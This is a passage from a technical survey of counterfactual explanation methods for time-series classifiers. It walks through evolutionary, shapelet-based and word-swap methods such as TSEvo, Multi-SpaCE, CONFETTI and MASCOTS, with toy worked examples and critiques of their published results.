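$$x' = x + D(z') - D(z)$$

With $z=1$ and $z'=2$ this gives $(0,\tfrac13,2,2,2,\tfrac13,0,0)$, at an L1 distance of 3.67 instead of 4.33. The sum keeps the details of the input, but it is no longer an output of the decoder, so it may not look real and must be classified again.

Small training sets make the error larger. LatentCF++ reports that good networks were hard to train on datasets with fewer than 500 series, partly because it used one architecture for all of them. Many UCR datasets are far below that size. However, the policy method's validity did not collapse on any of its 13 datasets, even though three of them (Chinatown, TwoLeadECG and Coffee) have only 20 to 28 training series. Choosing the code length separately for each dataset may have helped. Low outlier scores mean less on such small datasets, because the detector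 learns what is normal from the same two dozen curves.

The spread of changes across the series is harder to fix, because it comes from the same links between time steps that make decoded series look real. With these links, the decoder cannot change one step without changing others. A decoded counterfactual usually changes almost every point, and even counting only changes large enough to see, it changes more points than needed to change the classifier's prediction. Shorter codes make this worse, since each number in the code then controls more of the curve.

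After the search, a user can reduce the spread by restoring the original values one stretch at a time and keeping each restoration that preserves the new class. In the example, with $z'$ just above 2, steps 2 and 6 go back to zero and the class remains B. The result is $(0,0,2,2,2,0,0,0)$, which is the Wachter method's answer and has the sharp edges that the decoder had smoothed away.

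## Evolutionary search that uses only the classifier's outputs

LASTS and the policy method need only the classifier's outputs, but they generate every counterfactual with a trained decoder. An evolutionary search generates counterfactuals without a decoder. It makes many random edits to the input, queries the classifier on each result, and builds the next round of edits from those that scored best. Schlegel and Seidl put four methods in this family: MOC, TSEvo, Sub-SpaCE and Multi-SpaCE. TX-Gen and CONFETTI also use evolutionary search.

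### Genetic algorithms and the Pareto front

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it over many generations. In each generation, it selects good candidates as parents, combines pairs of parents into children (crossover), and makes small random changes to the children (mutation).

In the worked example, a candidate can be a mask of eight yes/no entries, where a yes at step $t$ means that the counterfactual takes the neighbour's value there:

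$$x'_t = \begin{cases} n_t & \text{if } m_t = 1\\ x_t & \text{if } m_t = 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose one parent marks steps 3 and 6 and the other marks steps 2 and 5. Each replaces only one of the three steps that matter, so the sum is 5 and the classifier returns A for both. Crossover after step 4 joins the first half of the first parent to the second half of the second, producing a child that marks steps 3 and 5. This raises the sum to 7, and the classifier returns B. A mutation that lengthens the child's first segment by one step gives 3, 4 and 5, and a second mutation that shortens the result gives 4 and 5.

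With several goals, there may be no single best candidate. For example, the goals might be a high probability of B and few changed points. Marking steps 3 and 4 gives a probability of 0.73 with 2 changed points, and marking steps 3 to 5 gives 0.95 with 3, so neither is better on both goals. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Marking steps 3 to 5 therefore dominates copying the whole neighbour, which also gives 0.95 but changes 5 points. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

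The unchanged input is also on this front, because no candidate can change fewer than zero points. Any method that treats changing the class as one of several goals has to handle this case.

Most methods in the family use NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for several goals that Deb and colleagues published in 2002. One generation works as follows:

1. Draw candidates in pairs and make the better of each pair a parent.
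2. Produce children by crossover and mutation.
3. Pool parents and children and sort them into fronts. The first is the Pareto front of the pool, the next is the Pareto front of what remains, and so on.
4. Fill the next generation front by front. If a front does not fit completely, keep its least crowded members.

To measure crowding, NSGA-II takes the gap between a candidate's two neighbours on the front for each goal, divides it by that goal's range, and adds up the results. It prefers candidates with large gaps, which spreads the survivors along the front and gives the user a range of compromises. The same measure breaks ties in step 1 when both candidates are on the same front. Parents compete with their children, so a good candidate is not lost just because its children are worse.

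### TSEvo: evolving the series itself

The dissertation of TSEvo's first author, Höllig (2025), *Methods for Enhancing Industrial Applications with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes the 2022 method in detail. TSEvo minimises three quantities: $O_1$, the L1 distance divided by the number of points; $O_2$, the share of points changed ($L_0$); and $O_3 = 1 - f_B(x')$, where $f_B(x')$ is the probability of the target class. If the user doesn't specify a target class, TSEvo uses the one with the second-highest probability.

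Each candidate in TSEvo is a complete time series paired with a window size. The first generation consists of copies of the input, so crossover has no effect until mutation makes them differ. Crossover then cuts both parents into windows, using the better parent's window size, and swaps some of the windows at matching positions.

New values enter through mutation, which draws on a reference set of series that the classifier puts in another class. There are three basic types:

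- Opposing information picks a random reference series and copies one of its windows into the same position in the candidate.
- Frequency mutation converts the candidate and a reference series into frequencies with a Fourier transform, replaces one band of the candidate's frequencies with the reference's, and converts back.
- Gaussian mutation replaces a value with a random draw from a normal distribution that has the reference set's mean and standard deviation at that time step.

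A combined version gives each candidate its own mutation type. Candidates with an unsuitable type tend to die out, so the user does not have to choose a type beforehand. The window size also mutates.

In the toy example, opposing information with a window of 2 and $n$ as the reference can succeed in one mutation. Copying the second window gives $(0,0,3,3,1,0,0,0)$, with $O_1 = 0.5$, $O_2 = 0.25$ and $O_3 = 0.27$. With a window of 3, copying steps 4 to 6 gives $(0,0,1,3,3,1,0,0)$, which has the same $O_3$ but worse $O_1$ (0.625) and $O_2$ (0.375). The candidate from the shorter window dominates, so selection carries its window size into the next generation.

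Höllig compared the mutation types on ten UCR and UEA datasets with a residual network, explaining the first 20 test series of each. Opposing information changed between 3% and 38% of the points, depending on the dataset. Frequency mutation changed between 66% and 100%, because altering one frequency band moves the whole curve. Höllig concludes that the most plausible mutation type depends on the dataset, but the evidence is thin, because the plausibility scores of the four versions differed by less than 0.01 on every dataset.

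None of the three objectives rewards a realistic curve, and Kan and colleagues note that TSEvo has no constraint that keeps its series within the data distribution. Any realism comes from the mutations. Because a candidate can combine windows from several reference series, TSEvo can't guarantee validity, and the same is true of DiscoX.

The objectives do not enforce a change of class either. The input itself has $O_1 = O_2 = 0$, so no candidate can dominate it. Software therefore needs a rule for picking an answer from the front. The reimplementation in tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.tsevo* returns the candidate closest to the input among those that change the class. If none do, it returns the candidate with the lowest value on the probability objective, even though this is not a counterfactual, and records the failure in its metadata. That may help explain why published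 validity figures for TSEvo range from 7% to 100%.

The reimplementation also differs from Höllig's description in ways that affect the result. It stops rewarding a higher target probability once that probability reaches 0.5, which favours counterfactuals near the decision boundary. It draws window sizes from 5, 10 and 20 instead of from 1 up to half the series length. It runs 100 generations by default, whereas the worked example in *TSEvo*, a documentation page from FZI, the research centre behind the original software, uses 500.

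### Sub-SpaCE: evolving a mask

TSEvo has to find a value for every time step. Sub-SpaCE, which came a year later, searches only for a mask that marks which steps to change, and takes the new values from the nearest unlike neighbour. For a series of 150 steps, it searches over 150 yes/no decisions instead of 150 real numbers.

Refoyo and Luengo (2025), in *Multi-SpaCE*, set out both this method and its successor. Sub-SpaCE is for univariate series and combines all its goals in one score, which it maximises:

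$$F(m) = w_1 f_B(x') - w_2\frac{\lVert m\rVert_0}{T} - w_3\left(\frac{S}{T/2}\right)^{\gamma} - w_4\frac{\max(0,\ r(x')-r(x))}{e_{\max}} - \nu\,\mathbf{1}[f(x')\neq B]$$

B is the neighbour's class, and the first term rewards a high probability for it. The next two terms penalise the share of marked steps and the number of separate segments $S$. The fourth penalises a counterfactual that an autoencoder reconstructs less well than the input, which suggests that the edit made the curve less typical. In this term, $r$ is the reconstruction error of a series and $e_{\max}$ is the largest such error in the training set. (The published formula has a minimum where this one has a maximum. Taken literally, it would ignore every increase in reconstruction error, contrary to the paper's description.) The last term subtracts a large constant $\nu$ from the score of any candidate that is not in class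 B.

Refoyo and Luengo set $\gamma = 0.25$ to penalise the first few segments heavily. On a series of 150 steps, going from one segment to two adds 0.064 to the segment term, compared with 0.013 if $\gamma$ were 1. With the weights they use in their later comparison (0.3 for the share of points changed and 0.4 for segments), a second segment is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of changed points by at least about 13, other things being equal.

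Ordinary mutation flips random entries of the mask, which scatters single-point changes along the series. Sub-SpaCE's mutations only lengthen or shorten existing segments, so a small mutation usually has a small effect on the score.

Sub-SpaCE builds its initial masks by marking the steps that a feature-attribution method scores as important, instead of choosing them at random. It adds noise so that the candidates differ. Refoyo and Luengo call Sub-SpaCE model-agnostic, which is true only if the attribution method needs nothing beyond the classifier's outputs.

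### Multi-SpaCE: the same mask without weights

The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ are hard to set before seeing any results. Multi-SpaCE instead treats the four terms as separate objectives and uses NSGA-II to find the Pareto front. It also starts from random masks instead of attribution-based ones, so it needs only the classifier's outputs.

Multi-SpaCE subtracts $\nu = 100$ from every objective of an invalid candidate, while the unpenalised terms are scaled to lie roughly between −1 and 1. Every valid candidate therefore dominates the unchanged input, which scores about −100 on all four objectives and would otherwise be on the Pareto front.

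The toy example has $2^8 = 256$ masks, few enough to check them all. Half are valid because they replace at least two of steps 3 to 5. The sparsest valid masks replace only steps 3 and 4, 4 and 5, or 3 and 5. The table uses the one-number autoencoder from the previous section and shows the last objective before division by $e_{\max}$.

| Steps replaced | Probability of B | Share changed | Segments | Rise in autoencoder error | On the front |
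|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4, or 4 and 5 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.50 | yes |
| 3 and 5 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.50 | no |
| 3 to 5 | 0.95 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.94 | yes |
| 2 to 5, or 3 to 6 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 | yes |
| 2 to 6 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 1 | 0 | yes |

Only the contiguity objective eliminates the pair 3 and 5, which ties with the other two pairs on every other objective. The complete neighbour (steps 2 to 6) was dominated when only probability and sparsity counted, but it is now on the front because the autoencoder rebuilds it perfectly. Also marking steps 1, 7 or 8 does not change the resulting series, since $x$ and $n$ are equal there, but it makes a mask less sparse, so those masks are dominated. Six of the 256 masks remain on the front.

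Someone still has to choose one of the six. For their comparison with other methods, Refoyo and Luengo apply Sub-SpaCE's weighted score to the finished front, with weights of 0.1 for probability, 0.3 for sparsity, 0.4 for segments and 0.2 for plausibility. The weights still affect the choice, but changing them no longer requires a new search. In the example, the choice also depends on $e_{\max}$. The complete neighbour scores highest if it is 2, and steps 3 to 5 score highest if it is 4. If the autoencoder reconstructs even one training series badly, $e_{\max}$ is large, which weakens the plausibility term for every input.

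### Several channels and the removal mutation

With $N$ channels, the mask can either be common to all channels or have a separate entry for each channel at each step. ArticularyWordRecognition has 9 channels and 144 steps, so a common mask has 144 entries and a mask with separate entries has 1,296. The common mask is easier to search, but it cannot change one channel without changing the others.

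Multi-SpaCE uses both common and separate masks. For the first 75 generations it evolves a population of 100 common masks, lengthening and shortening segments. For the last 25 it switches to separate masks and uses only a removal mutation, which deletes a whole segment from one channel with probability 0.75. A segment shared by all nine channels can therefore end up in only the two or three needed to change the classifier's prediction. Removal can't move the ends of a segment in one channel, so the remaining channels tend to change over the same stretch of time.

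Refoyo and Luengo chose this order by experiment. Removal gave clearly worse results when used alongside the other mutations from the beginning, but it helped when used only at the end. They made these choices on eight multivariate datasets that are also in their main comparison, which probably gives Multi-SpaCE a small advantage there.

They also varied the probabilities of lengthening and shortening, always keeping the two equal. Multi-SpaCE lengthens first and then shortens, so the two often cancel out. With both probabilities at 0.75, each end of a long segment moves outwards with probability $0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.19$ and inwards with the same probability, and setting both to 0.25 gives the same figures. In the experiments, these two settings had identical average ranks on plausibility, and 0.5, which moves the ends most often, did best.

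In one of their examples, from ArticularyWordRecognition, the most plausible counterfactuals changed all channels over the same time steps. The sparser ones changed different channels at different times and had higher outlier scores. This fits the concern that CoMTE's swaps break correlations between channels. CoMTE returns only one compromise, whereas the front lets users see how much plausibility they lose with each gain in sparsity.

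### Why Multi-SpaCE's validity holds

Refoyo and Luengo credit the penalty for their method's perfect validity. The penalty ensures that a valid mask ranks above an invalid one, but it cannot create a valid mask when the population contains none.

Multi-SpaCE starts with masks that each mark 20% of the entries. If no candidate is valid after 50 generations, it restarts with 40%, then 60%, and so on up to 100%. At 100%, every mask copies the whole neighbour, so Multi-SpaCE has the same guarantee of validity as Native Guide. For both methods, the guarantee fails if the software chooses the neighbour by its true label.

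### TX-Gen: modelling the difference from a reference

*TX-Gen*, by Huang, Kitharidis and colleagues, represents each candidate as three integers, regardless of the length of the series: the start and end of a segment, and the index of a reference series.

The references are four training series from other predicted classes, and TX-Gen chooses them by the classifier's outputs, not by their shape. The distance between two series is the Jensen–Shannon distance between their class probabilities $p$ and $q$:

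$$D_f = \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\bar p)}, \qquad \bar p = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With base-2 logarithms, $D_f$ lies between 0 and 1. With two classes, this rule selects the training series that the classifier puts in the other class with the least confidence. These series are near the decision boundary, but they may look nothing like the input.

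NSGA-II then minimises two objectives. One is the smallest distance $D_f$ between the candidate and the references, or 1.01 if the class has not changed. The other is the average of the share of points changed and the relative size of the change, $\lVert x'-x\rVert_2/(\lVert x'\rVert_2+\lVert x\rVert_2)$. Unlike in Multi-SpaCE, the penalty for not changing the class applies to only one objective. An invalid candidate with a tiny change can therefore remain on the Pareto front, so users should filter out invalid candidates.

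Crossover favours short segments with little overlap. For example, parents covering steps 10 to 30 and 20 to 50 produce children covering 10 to 20 and 30 to 50. Neither child covers steps 20 to 30, which both parents shared and which are arguably the most promising, although the parents can survive into the next generation.

Mutation draws a segment's new length from a binomial distribution whose mean depends on the current length. In a 40-step series with a preferred segment length of 16, a 5-step segment grows to 8 steps on average, and a 40-step segment shrinks to 14.

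To fill the segment, TX-Gen takes the difference between the reference and the input, $d_t = \tilde x_t - x_t$, over the segment and a few steps on either side. It fits an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from the values just before it, and adds the predictions $\hat d_t$ to the input:

$$\hat d_t = a + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i\, d_{t-i}, \qquad x'_t = x_t + \hat d_t$$

In the toy example with $n$ as the reference, the difference over steps 2 to 6 is $(1,2,2,2,1)$. A model that looks back one step fits as $\hat d_t = 2.33 - 0.33\,d_{t-1}$. For the segment from step 3 to step 5 this gives

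$$x' = (0,0,3,2.67,2.67,0,0,0)$$

with a sum of 8.33 and a probability of B of 0.91. The values are a smoothed version of the neighbour's. The smoothing stops at the ends of the segment, so the jump from 0 to 3 between steps 2 and 3 is the same as in Native Guide's result. Refoyo and Luengo suspect that such a simple model lacks the flexibility for more complex data. TX-Gen does not copy the reference's values directly, but it can't work without a reference.

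Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that a method in this family works on classifiers other than neural networks. They tested TX-Gen on seven UCR datasets with two classifiers. One uses Catch22, a set of 22 summary statistics of the series, and the other is a forest of decision trees. TX-Gen returned a valid counterfactual for every input with both classifiers.

TX-Gen also returns several distinct valid counterfactuals per input, on average between 4 and 25 depending on the dataset and classifier. Each one changes a single segment, so if a classifier relies on two distant parts of the series, the segment has to span everything in between. Huang and colleagues suggest combining segments from several counterfactuals, but the classifier would have to be queried again on the combined series, because two edits that each change the class may not do so together. TX-Gen handles only univariate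 series so far.

### CONFETTI: narrowing the search with an activation map

The space of possible masks over many channels and time steps is very large. *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduces CONFETTI, which first uses Native Guide's procedure to find a short window and then evolves a mask only inside it.

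1. Find the nearest unlike neighbour by predicted class, skipping any whose predicted class has a probability below a threshold $\theta$. If none qualifies, stop without an answer.
2. Compute the neighbour's class activation map and find the window of two steps with the largest total weight.
3. Copy the neighbour's values in that window into the input, in all channels. If the target probability is below $\theta$, lengthen the window by one step and repeat.
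4. Run a genetic algorithm on masks inside the window, with a separate entry for each channel and step.
5. Shrink the window and repeat step 4 until no solution remains.

The genetic algorithm, NSGA-III, has three objectives (target probability, share of values changed and distance to the input) and requires every solution to reach the probability $\theta$. It replaces the crowding measure of its predecessor, NSGA-II, with evenly spaced directions, each representing a different balance between the objectives, and keeps candidates close to each direction. Höllig had decided against using NSGA-III in TSEvo because the algorithm's results depend heavily on the shape of the Pareto front.

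With $\theta = 0.51$, the toy search immediately accepts the window over steps 3 and 4, with a probability of 0.73. No smaller mask inside it is valid, so the final mask covers both steps. With $\theta = 0.95$, the window has to grow to steps 3 to 5. A higher threshold gives a more convincing member of the target class but requires more changes.

Paredes Cetina and colleagues prove that no returned counterfactual changes more values than the plain copy from step 3, because nothing outside the window ever changes and the window never grows after that step. Step 3 can end with the complete neighbour, which qualifies because of the threshold in step 1, so CONFETTI has the same guarantee of validity as Native Guide. The paper is inconsistent about step 5, which shortens the window one step at a time in the description but halves it and then uses binary search in the proof.

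CONFETTI has no contiguity objective, and its mutation flips single entries. Inside a window over steps 3 to 5, it would score changes at steps 3 and 5 the same as changes at steps 3 and 4. The window keeps all the changes in one stretch of time, but they can be scattered across steps and channels within it.

The user sets a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for the final choice, with higher values favouring probability over sparsity. Like Multi-SpaCE's weights, $\alpha$ applies only after the search. In the paper's tests, sparsity changed noticeably only when $\alpha$ was close to 0 or 1.

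CONFETTI can use activation maps only with certain convolutional networks. For other classifiers, it skips steps 2 and 3 and runs the genetic algorithm without a window from the activation map. The paper calls this mode fully model-agnostic, which is fair because it needs only the classifier's outputs. But it loses the short window that made the search manageable, and the proof no longer applies because there is no plain copy to compare against. The published experiments used two convolutional networks with activation maps, so they don't show how well this mode works.

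### What the search gains and what it still borrows

A very confident classifier causes these algorithms less trouble because they compare candidates instead of following a gradient. With the steeper toy classifier $\sigma(10(s-6))$, whose gradient was too small to follow, replacing one of steps 3 to 5 raises the probability of B from about $10^{-13}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$. The new probability is still tiny, but selection depends only on which candidate ranks higher.

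TX-Gen cannot run on a classifier that returns only labels, because it selects its references and scores its candidates by probabilities. TSEvo's $O_3$ would become 0 or 1 and could not guide the search. Multi-SpaCE would be affected least, because its penalty needs only the label and three of its four objectives don't use the classifier. It could still rank valid masks, but it would have to find the first one by chance or by restarting with fuller masks. None of the papers tests this setting.

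All of these methods still need series from another class. If the classifier assigns every reference series to the input's class, tscf-eval's version of TSEvo returns the input unchanged, and CONFETTI stops without returning a counterfactual. Multi-SpaCE also needs an autoencoder, but only for scoring. Refoyo and Luengo trained eight autoencoders for each dataset and kept the one with the lowest reconstruction error.

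Like Native Guide's counterfactuals, those made with masks overshoot the decision boundary, and a heartbeat can still end up with two peaks. Multi-SpaCE's autoencoder term should penalise the second peak, which Native Guide cannot do, but the search can only choose among the masks that this one neighbour allows. Refoyo and Luengo propose taking the new values from a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model, instead of from the neighbour.

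## Replacing patterns and learning edits by trial and error

An evolutionary search decides point by point which values to take from another series, but people who read curves tend to think in larger units, such as a dip before a peak. SETS, Time-CF and MASCOTS edit the series in these larger units, replacing one pattern with another. CFWoT needs only the input and the classifier, and learns by trial and error which edits change the class. None of the four methods uses the classifier's gradients.

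### SETS: removing one class's shapelets and inserting another's

Bahri, Filali Boubrahimi and Hamdi (2022), in *Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series*, built SETS on a vocabulary of shapelets (short subsequences typical of one class), which it mines once per dataset. The mining algorithm, the shapelet transform, cuts candidates $S$ out of the training series, slides each one along every training series $T$, and records the smallest distance it finds:

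$$\text{sDist}(S,T) = \min_{w \in W} \text{dist}(S,w)$$

where $W$ contains all windows of $T$ that are as long as $S$. A candidate is useful if these distances separate the classes well. SETS counts a window as an occurrence of the shapelet if the distance is below a threshold, and keeps only the shapelets that occur in a single class. It also stores the average position of each shapelet's occurrences.

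To move a series from class A to class B, SETS takes the channels in order, starting with the one that has the best shapelet, and makes two kinds of edit:

1. Removal overwrites each class A shapelet in the channel with the values that the nearest class B training series has at the same time steps.
2. Insertion writes class B shapelets into the channel at their average positions, rescaled to the channel's range.

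SETS stops as soon as the class changes. If no single channel is enough, it combines the edits from several channels.

In the worked example, suppose the plateau $(1,1,1)$ is a class A shapelet. If we ignore the rescaling, removal copies the neighbour's values into steps 3 to 5 and gives $(0,0,3,3,3,0,0,0)$. The classifier returns B, so SETS skips insertion. Here SETS does much the same as Native Guide, except that the mined shapelet determines the window. It doesn't use activation maps or autoencoders, but it still needs a neighbour.

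SETS mines its vocabulary of shapelets from the classes in the dataset, so the vocabulary may contain nothing that affects a classifier relying on some other feature. SETS inserts each shapelet at its average position, so one that occurs early in half of the series and late in the other half goes in the middle, where it never occurs. SETS also cannot guarantee a change of class, because its edits never turn the series into a complete copy of a neighbour.

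Bahri and colleagues tested SETS on 1,354 recordings of solar magnetic activity, each with 60 time steps covering 12 hours. The four classes give the strength of the largest flare in the 12 hours after the recording. They mined shapelets for four hours, sampling candidates at random because trying all of them would take too long. They then generated counterfactuals for a simple neural network, one per test series for each of the three other classes, or 1,221 in all.

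| Score (lower is better) | Native Guide | CoMTE | SETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median L1 | 836.68 | 2148.37 | 86.41 |
| Median L-infinity | 4.17 | 6.96 | 2.47 |
| Median number of steps changed | 130.01 | 159.65 | 8.11 |
| Share flagged, Isolation Forest | 0.28 | 0.004 | 0.0 |
| Share flagged, one-class SVM | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

SETS has the best score in every row, but the numbers of changed steps can't be right as described. Eight changes of at most 2.5 each add up to at most 20, while the median L1 distance is 86. The ranking is probably sound, since the distances agree with it. The comparison uses the blending version of Native Guide, so its sparsity was bound to be poor.

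Its mean L1 distance was even stranger, at $1.4 \times 10^{12}$, because of 11 extreme counterfactuals. A weighted average of two series cannot lie that far from either of them. According to Bahri and colleagues, the software keeps raising the neighbour's weight until the class changes, so the weight probably went past 1, making the input's weight negative. The paper does not report how often SETS itself failed. Other groups have since included SETS in their benchmarks.

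### Time-CF: pieces of artificial series

*Shapelet-based Model-agnostic Counterfactual Local Explanations for Time Series Classification* presents Time-CF, which replaces the real neighbour with artificial series. They come from TimeGAN, a generative adversarial network for time series. Such a network has two parts that train against each other: a generator turns random numbers into series, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Time-CF works as follows:

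1. Mine shapelets with a random version of the shapelet transform and keep the most informative ones.
2. Train TimeGAN on all training series except those with the input's label, and generate a set of artificial series.
3. For each shapelet of the input's class, look up the time interval it came from and cut the same interval out of every artificial series.
4. Paste each piece into the input, query the classifier, and keep the results that change the class. Return the one with the fewest changed points.

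The shapelet therefore determines only which steps to edit, not their new values. If the toy shapelet covers steps 3 to 5 and TimeGAN generates $(0,0.9,2.8,3.1,2.9,0.8,0,0)$, the result is $(0,0,2.8,3.1,2.9,0,0,0)$, which sums to 8.8 and is classified as B. The interval comes from the shapelet's position in its source training series, so if the same pattern occurs a few steps later in the input, Time-CF edits the wrong steps.

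Time-CF doesn't need a nearest neighbour or gradients, but it does need enough series from the other classes to train a generator. If there are more than two classes, the generator learns a mixture of all the other classes.

The paper tested Time-CF on four two-class UCR datasets with four classifiers: a convolutional network, a nearest-neighbour classifier, and two tree-based classifiers that use summary features of the series. Compared with Native Guide and mlxtend, a general-purpose Python library, Time-CF had the lowest L1 distance on all four datasets and left the most points unchanged. It often found no counterfactual on Wafer, a semiconductor dataset with very unequal classes. The paper states that TimeGAN ensures at least one counterfactual if the training set is large and balanced enough, but the algorithm does not guarantee this, because it pastes in pieces no longer than the shapelets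 and, unlike Native Guide, cannot fall back on a complete neighbour.

### MASCOTS: writing a series as words

Płudowski, Spinnato and colleagues (2025), in *MASCOTS*, use neither a neighbour nor a generator. Their method describes a series by the patterns it contains and how often each occurs, much as a simple text classifier describes a document by its word counts. This description is the Bag-of-Receptive-Fields, and building it takes five steps:

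1. Slide a window of $w$ steps along each channel.
2. Standardise each window by subtracting its mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Cut the window into $l$ equal segments and average each one.
4. Replace each average with a symbol. With three symbols, the breakpoints are −0.43 and 0.43, which split a normal distribution into three equally likely parts. The symbols 0, 1 and 2 then stand for low, medium and high.
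5. Count how often each word of $l$ symbols occurs in each channel.

A receptive field can skip time steps, but Płudowski and colleagues disable this so that every word describes consecutive steps. Their words have two or four symbols, and their windows range from 8 steps to nearly the whole series.

With one window of eight steps split into four segments, the toy input $x = (0,0,1,1,1,0,0,0)$ has segment averages of 0, 1, 0.5 and 0. The mean of $x$ is 0.375 and its standard deviation is 0.484, so the standardised averages are −0.77, 1.29, 0.26 and −0.77, and the word is 0210. The same steps turn $n = (0,1,3,3,3,1,0,0)$ into 0220.

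### Choosing which words to swap

MASCOTS next needs to know which words matter to the classifier. It runs the classifier on a set of training series and trains a surrogate, a small neural network, to predict the classifier's answers from the word counts. An attribution method, Deep SHAP, then gives each word $k$ a value $\phi_k$, the contribution of its count to the surrogate's score for the current class. MASCOTS picks two words:

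$$p^{+} = \arg\max_{k\,:\,\text{count}_k > 0} \phi_k, \qquad p^{-} = \arg\min_{k}\ \big(\phi_k + \lambda\,\lVert p^{+}-p_k\rVert_1\big)$$

The word $p^{+}$ is the one in the series that most supports the current class, and $p^{-}$ is meant to be the one that counts most strongly against it. A penalty weighted by $\lambda$ favours replacements that resemble the original word. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty for replacing 0210 is 0.1 if the new word is 0220 and 0.6 if it is 2012.

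The formula for $p^{-}$ can be misleading for words that do not occur in the series. In a roughly linear surrogate, a word's contribution is its weight times the difference between its count and its average count. Suppose a word supports the current class with a weight of 2, occurs 0.5 times per series on average and is missing from this one. Its contribution is $2 \times (0-0.5) = -1$, so it looks like evidence against the class, although inserting it would strengthen the class. Unless the software excludes such words, some swaps will move the prediction in the wrong direction.

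### From symbols back to a curve

A swap has to change the actual values so that the window produces the new word. For each segment $i$, MASCOTS takes the standardised average $\bar x_i$ and the central value $q_i$ of the target symbol's range, and shifts every step in the segment by

$$\delta_i = (q_i - \bar x_i)\,\sigma$$

Segments whose symbol stays the same do not move. The published formula also adds $\mu$, which is probably a mistake because it would shift even a segment that already has the right value. If the word occurs in several places, MASCOTS picks one at random.

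Replacing 0210 with 0220 in the toy input changes only the third segment, which covers steps 5 and 6. The central value of "high" is about 0.97, so the shift is $(0.97-0.26)\times 0.484 = 0.34$, and the series becomes

$$x' = (0,0,1,1,1.34,0.34,0,0)$$

The bump is now wider, as the new word requires. Each segment moves as a block, which preserves the small details inside it, but the curve can jump at the segment's edges.

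MASCOTS then queries the classifier. If the class has not changed, it converts the edited series into words again, recomputes the contributions and makes another swap, up to a limit of 20. In the example, the probability of B has risen only from 0.05 to 0.07, so the loop continues.

MASCOTS may never succeed here, because the toy classifier depends on the height of the plateau and the words don't record height. The series $(0,0,3,3,3,0,0,0)$ belongs to class B but has the same word as $x$, since standardising the window removes the difference in height. MASCOTS suits a heartbeat classifier that responds to the shape of a wave much better than one that responds to its voltage.

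### How MASCOTS scored

Płudowski and colleagues used six univariate datasets (TwoLeadECG, GunPoint, Earthquakes, Coffee, Wine and ItalyPowerDemand) and four multivariate ones (BasicMotions, Cricket, Epilepsy and RacketSports). They chose InceptionTime, an ensemble of convolutional networks, as the classifier because the two competitors, Glacier and M-CELS, need gradients. Glacier ran only on the univariate data. The averages below are from the conference version. Sparsity is the share of points left unchanged and plausibility is the share that an Isolation Forest accepts, so higher is better for both. Proximity is the distance per data point.

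| Data | Method | Validity | Proximity | Sparsity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate | MASCOTS, λ = 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Univariate | MASCOTS, λ = 0 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Univariate | M-CELS | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Univariate | Glacier | 0.41 | 2.32 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Multivariate | MASCOTS, λ = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Multivariate | MASCOTS, λ = 0 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
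| Multivariate | M-CELS | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

MASCOTS changes far fewer points than its competitors and typically needs at most three swaps to change the class. But it fails on more than half of the univariate series and more than four fifths of the multivariate ones. The proximity and sparsity scores include those failures. The penalty helps on univariate data, where $\lambda = 0.1$ reduced the distance by about a third without lowering validity.

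The multivariate results are weak evidence about any of the methods because the classifier was poor. InceptionTime reached 24% accuracy on the 12 classes of Cricket and 30% on the four classes of Epilepsy, where guessing would give about 25%. The surrogate agreed with the classifier on only 60% of Cricket series and 64% of RacketSports series, so the word contributions often didn't reflect the classifier being explained. The two agreed on every series in TwoLeadECG, GunPoint and Coffee.

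M-CELS also did suspiciously badly. It left 49% of points unchanged on both kinds of data, with a standard deviation of 0.00 across datasets. Because its threshold is 0.5, an untrained random mask would also leave about half of the points unchanged. Płudowski and colleagues had switched off its budget and smoothness losses and found that this improved validity. In the soft-DTW comparison, M-CELS changed the class for every Coffee series and 97% of TwoLeadECG series, which would give it an average validity of 0.33 over six datasets even if it failed on the other four. MASCOTS's lead over M-CELS in validity may therefore come from how M-CELS was run here.

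The stronger arguments for MASCOTS are the form of its explanations and the classifiers it can handle. Płudowski and colleagues applied it to MultiRocket-Hydra, a highly accurate classifier that Glacier and M-CELS cannot explain because parts of it are not neural networks. The classifier had labelled a TwoLeadECG heartbeat abnormal. MASCOTS first replaced the pattern at indices 10 to 25 with high, high, medium, low, which barely changed the classifier's output but changed the word contributions. It then replaced the pattern at indices 30 to 37 with high, medium, low, low, and the class changed to normal. An engineer can understand these two edits without a plot. However, this is a single example, and the paper reports no scores for this classifier.

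MASCOTS can work with a classifier that returns only labels, and it needs few queries, one for each training series and then one per swap. But it requires a representative set of series, which can be unlabelled, and a surrogate that imitates the classifier well.

### CFWoT: learning edits for one input

Every method described so far that uses only the classifier's outputs has needed other series, either to copy from or to train a model on. Sun, Aoki and Wilson (2024) remove that requirement in *No Dtrain*. They first called their method CFWoT, for counterfactual explanations without training datasets, and renamed it NTD-CFE in the 2025 journal version.

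CFWoT uses reinforcement learning, as does the policy that Li and colleagues train in an autoencoder's space. But CFWoT trains a new policy for each input and edits the series directly, in several steps:

- The state is the current version of the series, which starts as the input.
- An action consists of a time step, a channel and a strength. The policy network outputs probabilities for the time steps and channels, and a mean and standard deviation from which it draws the strength.
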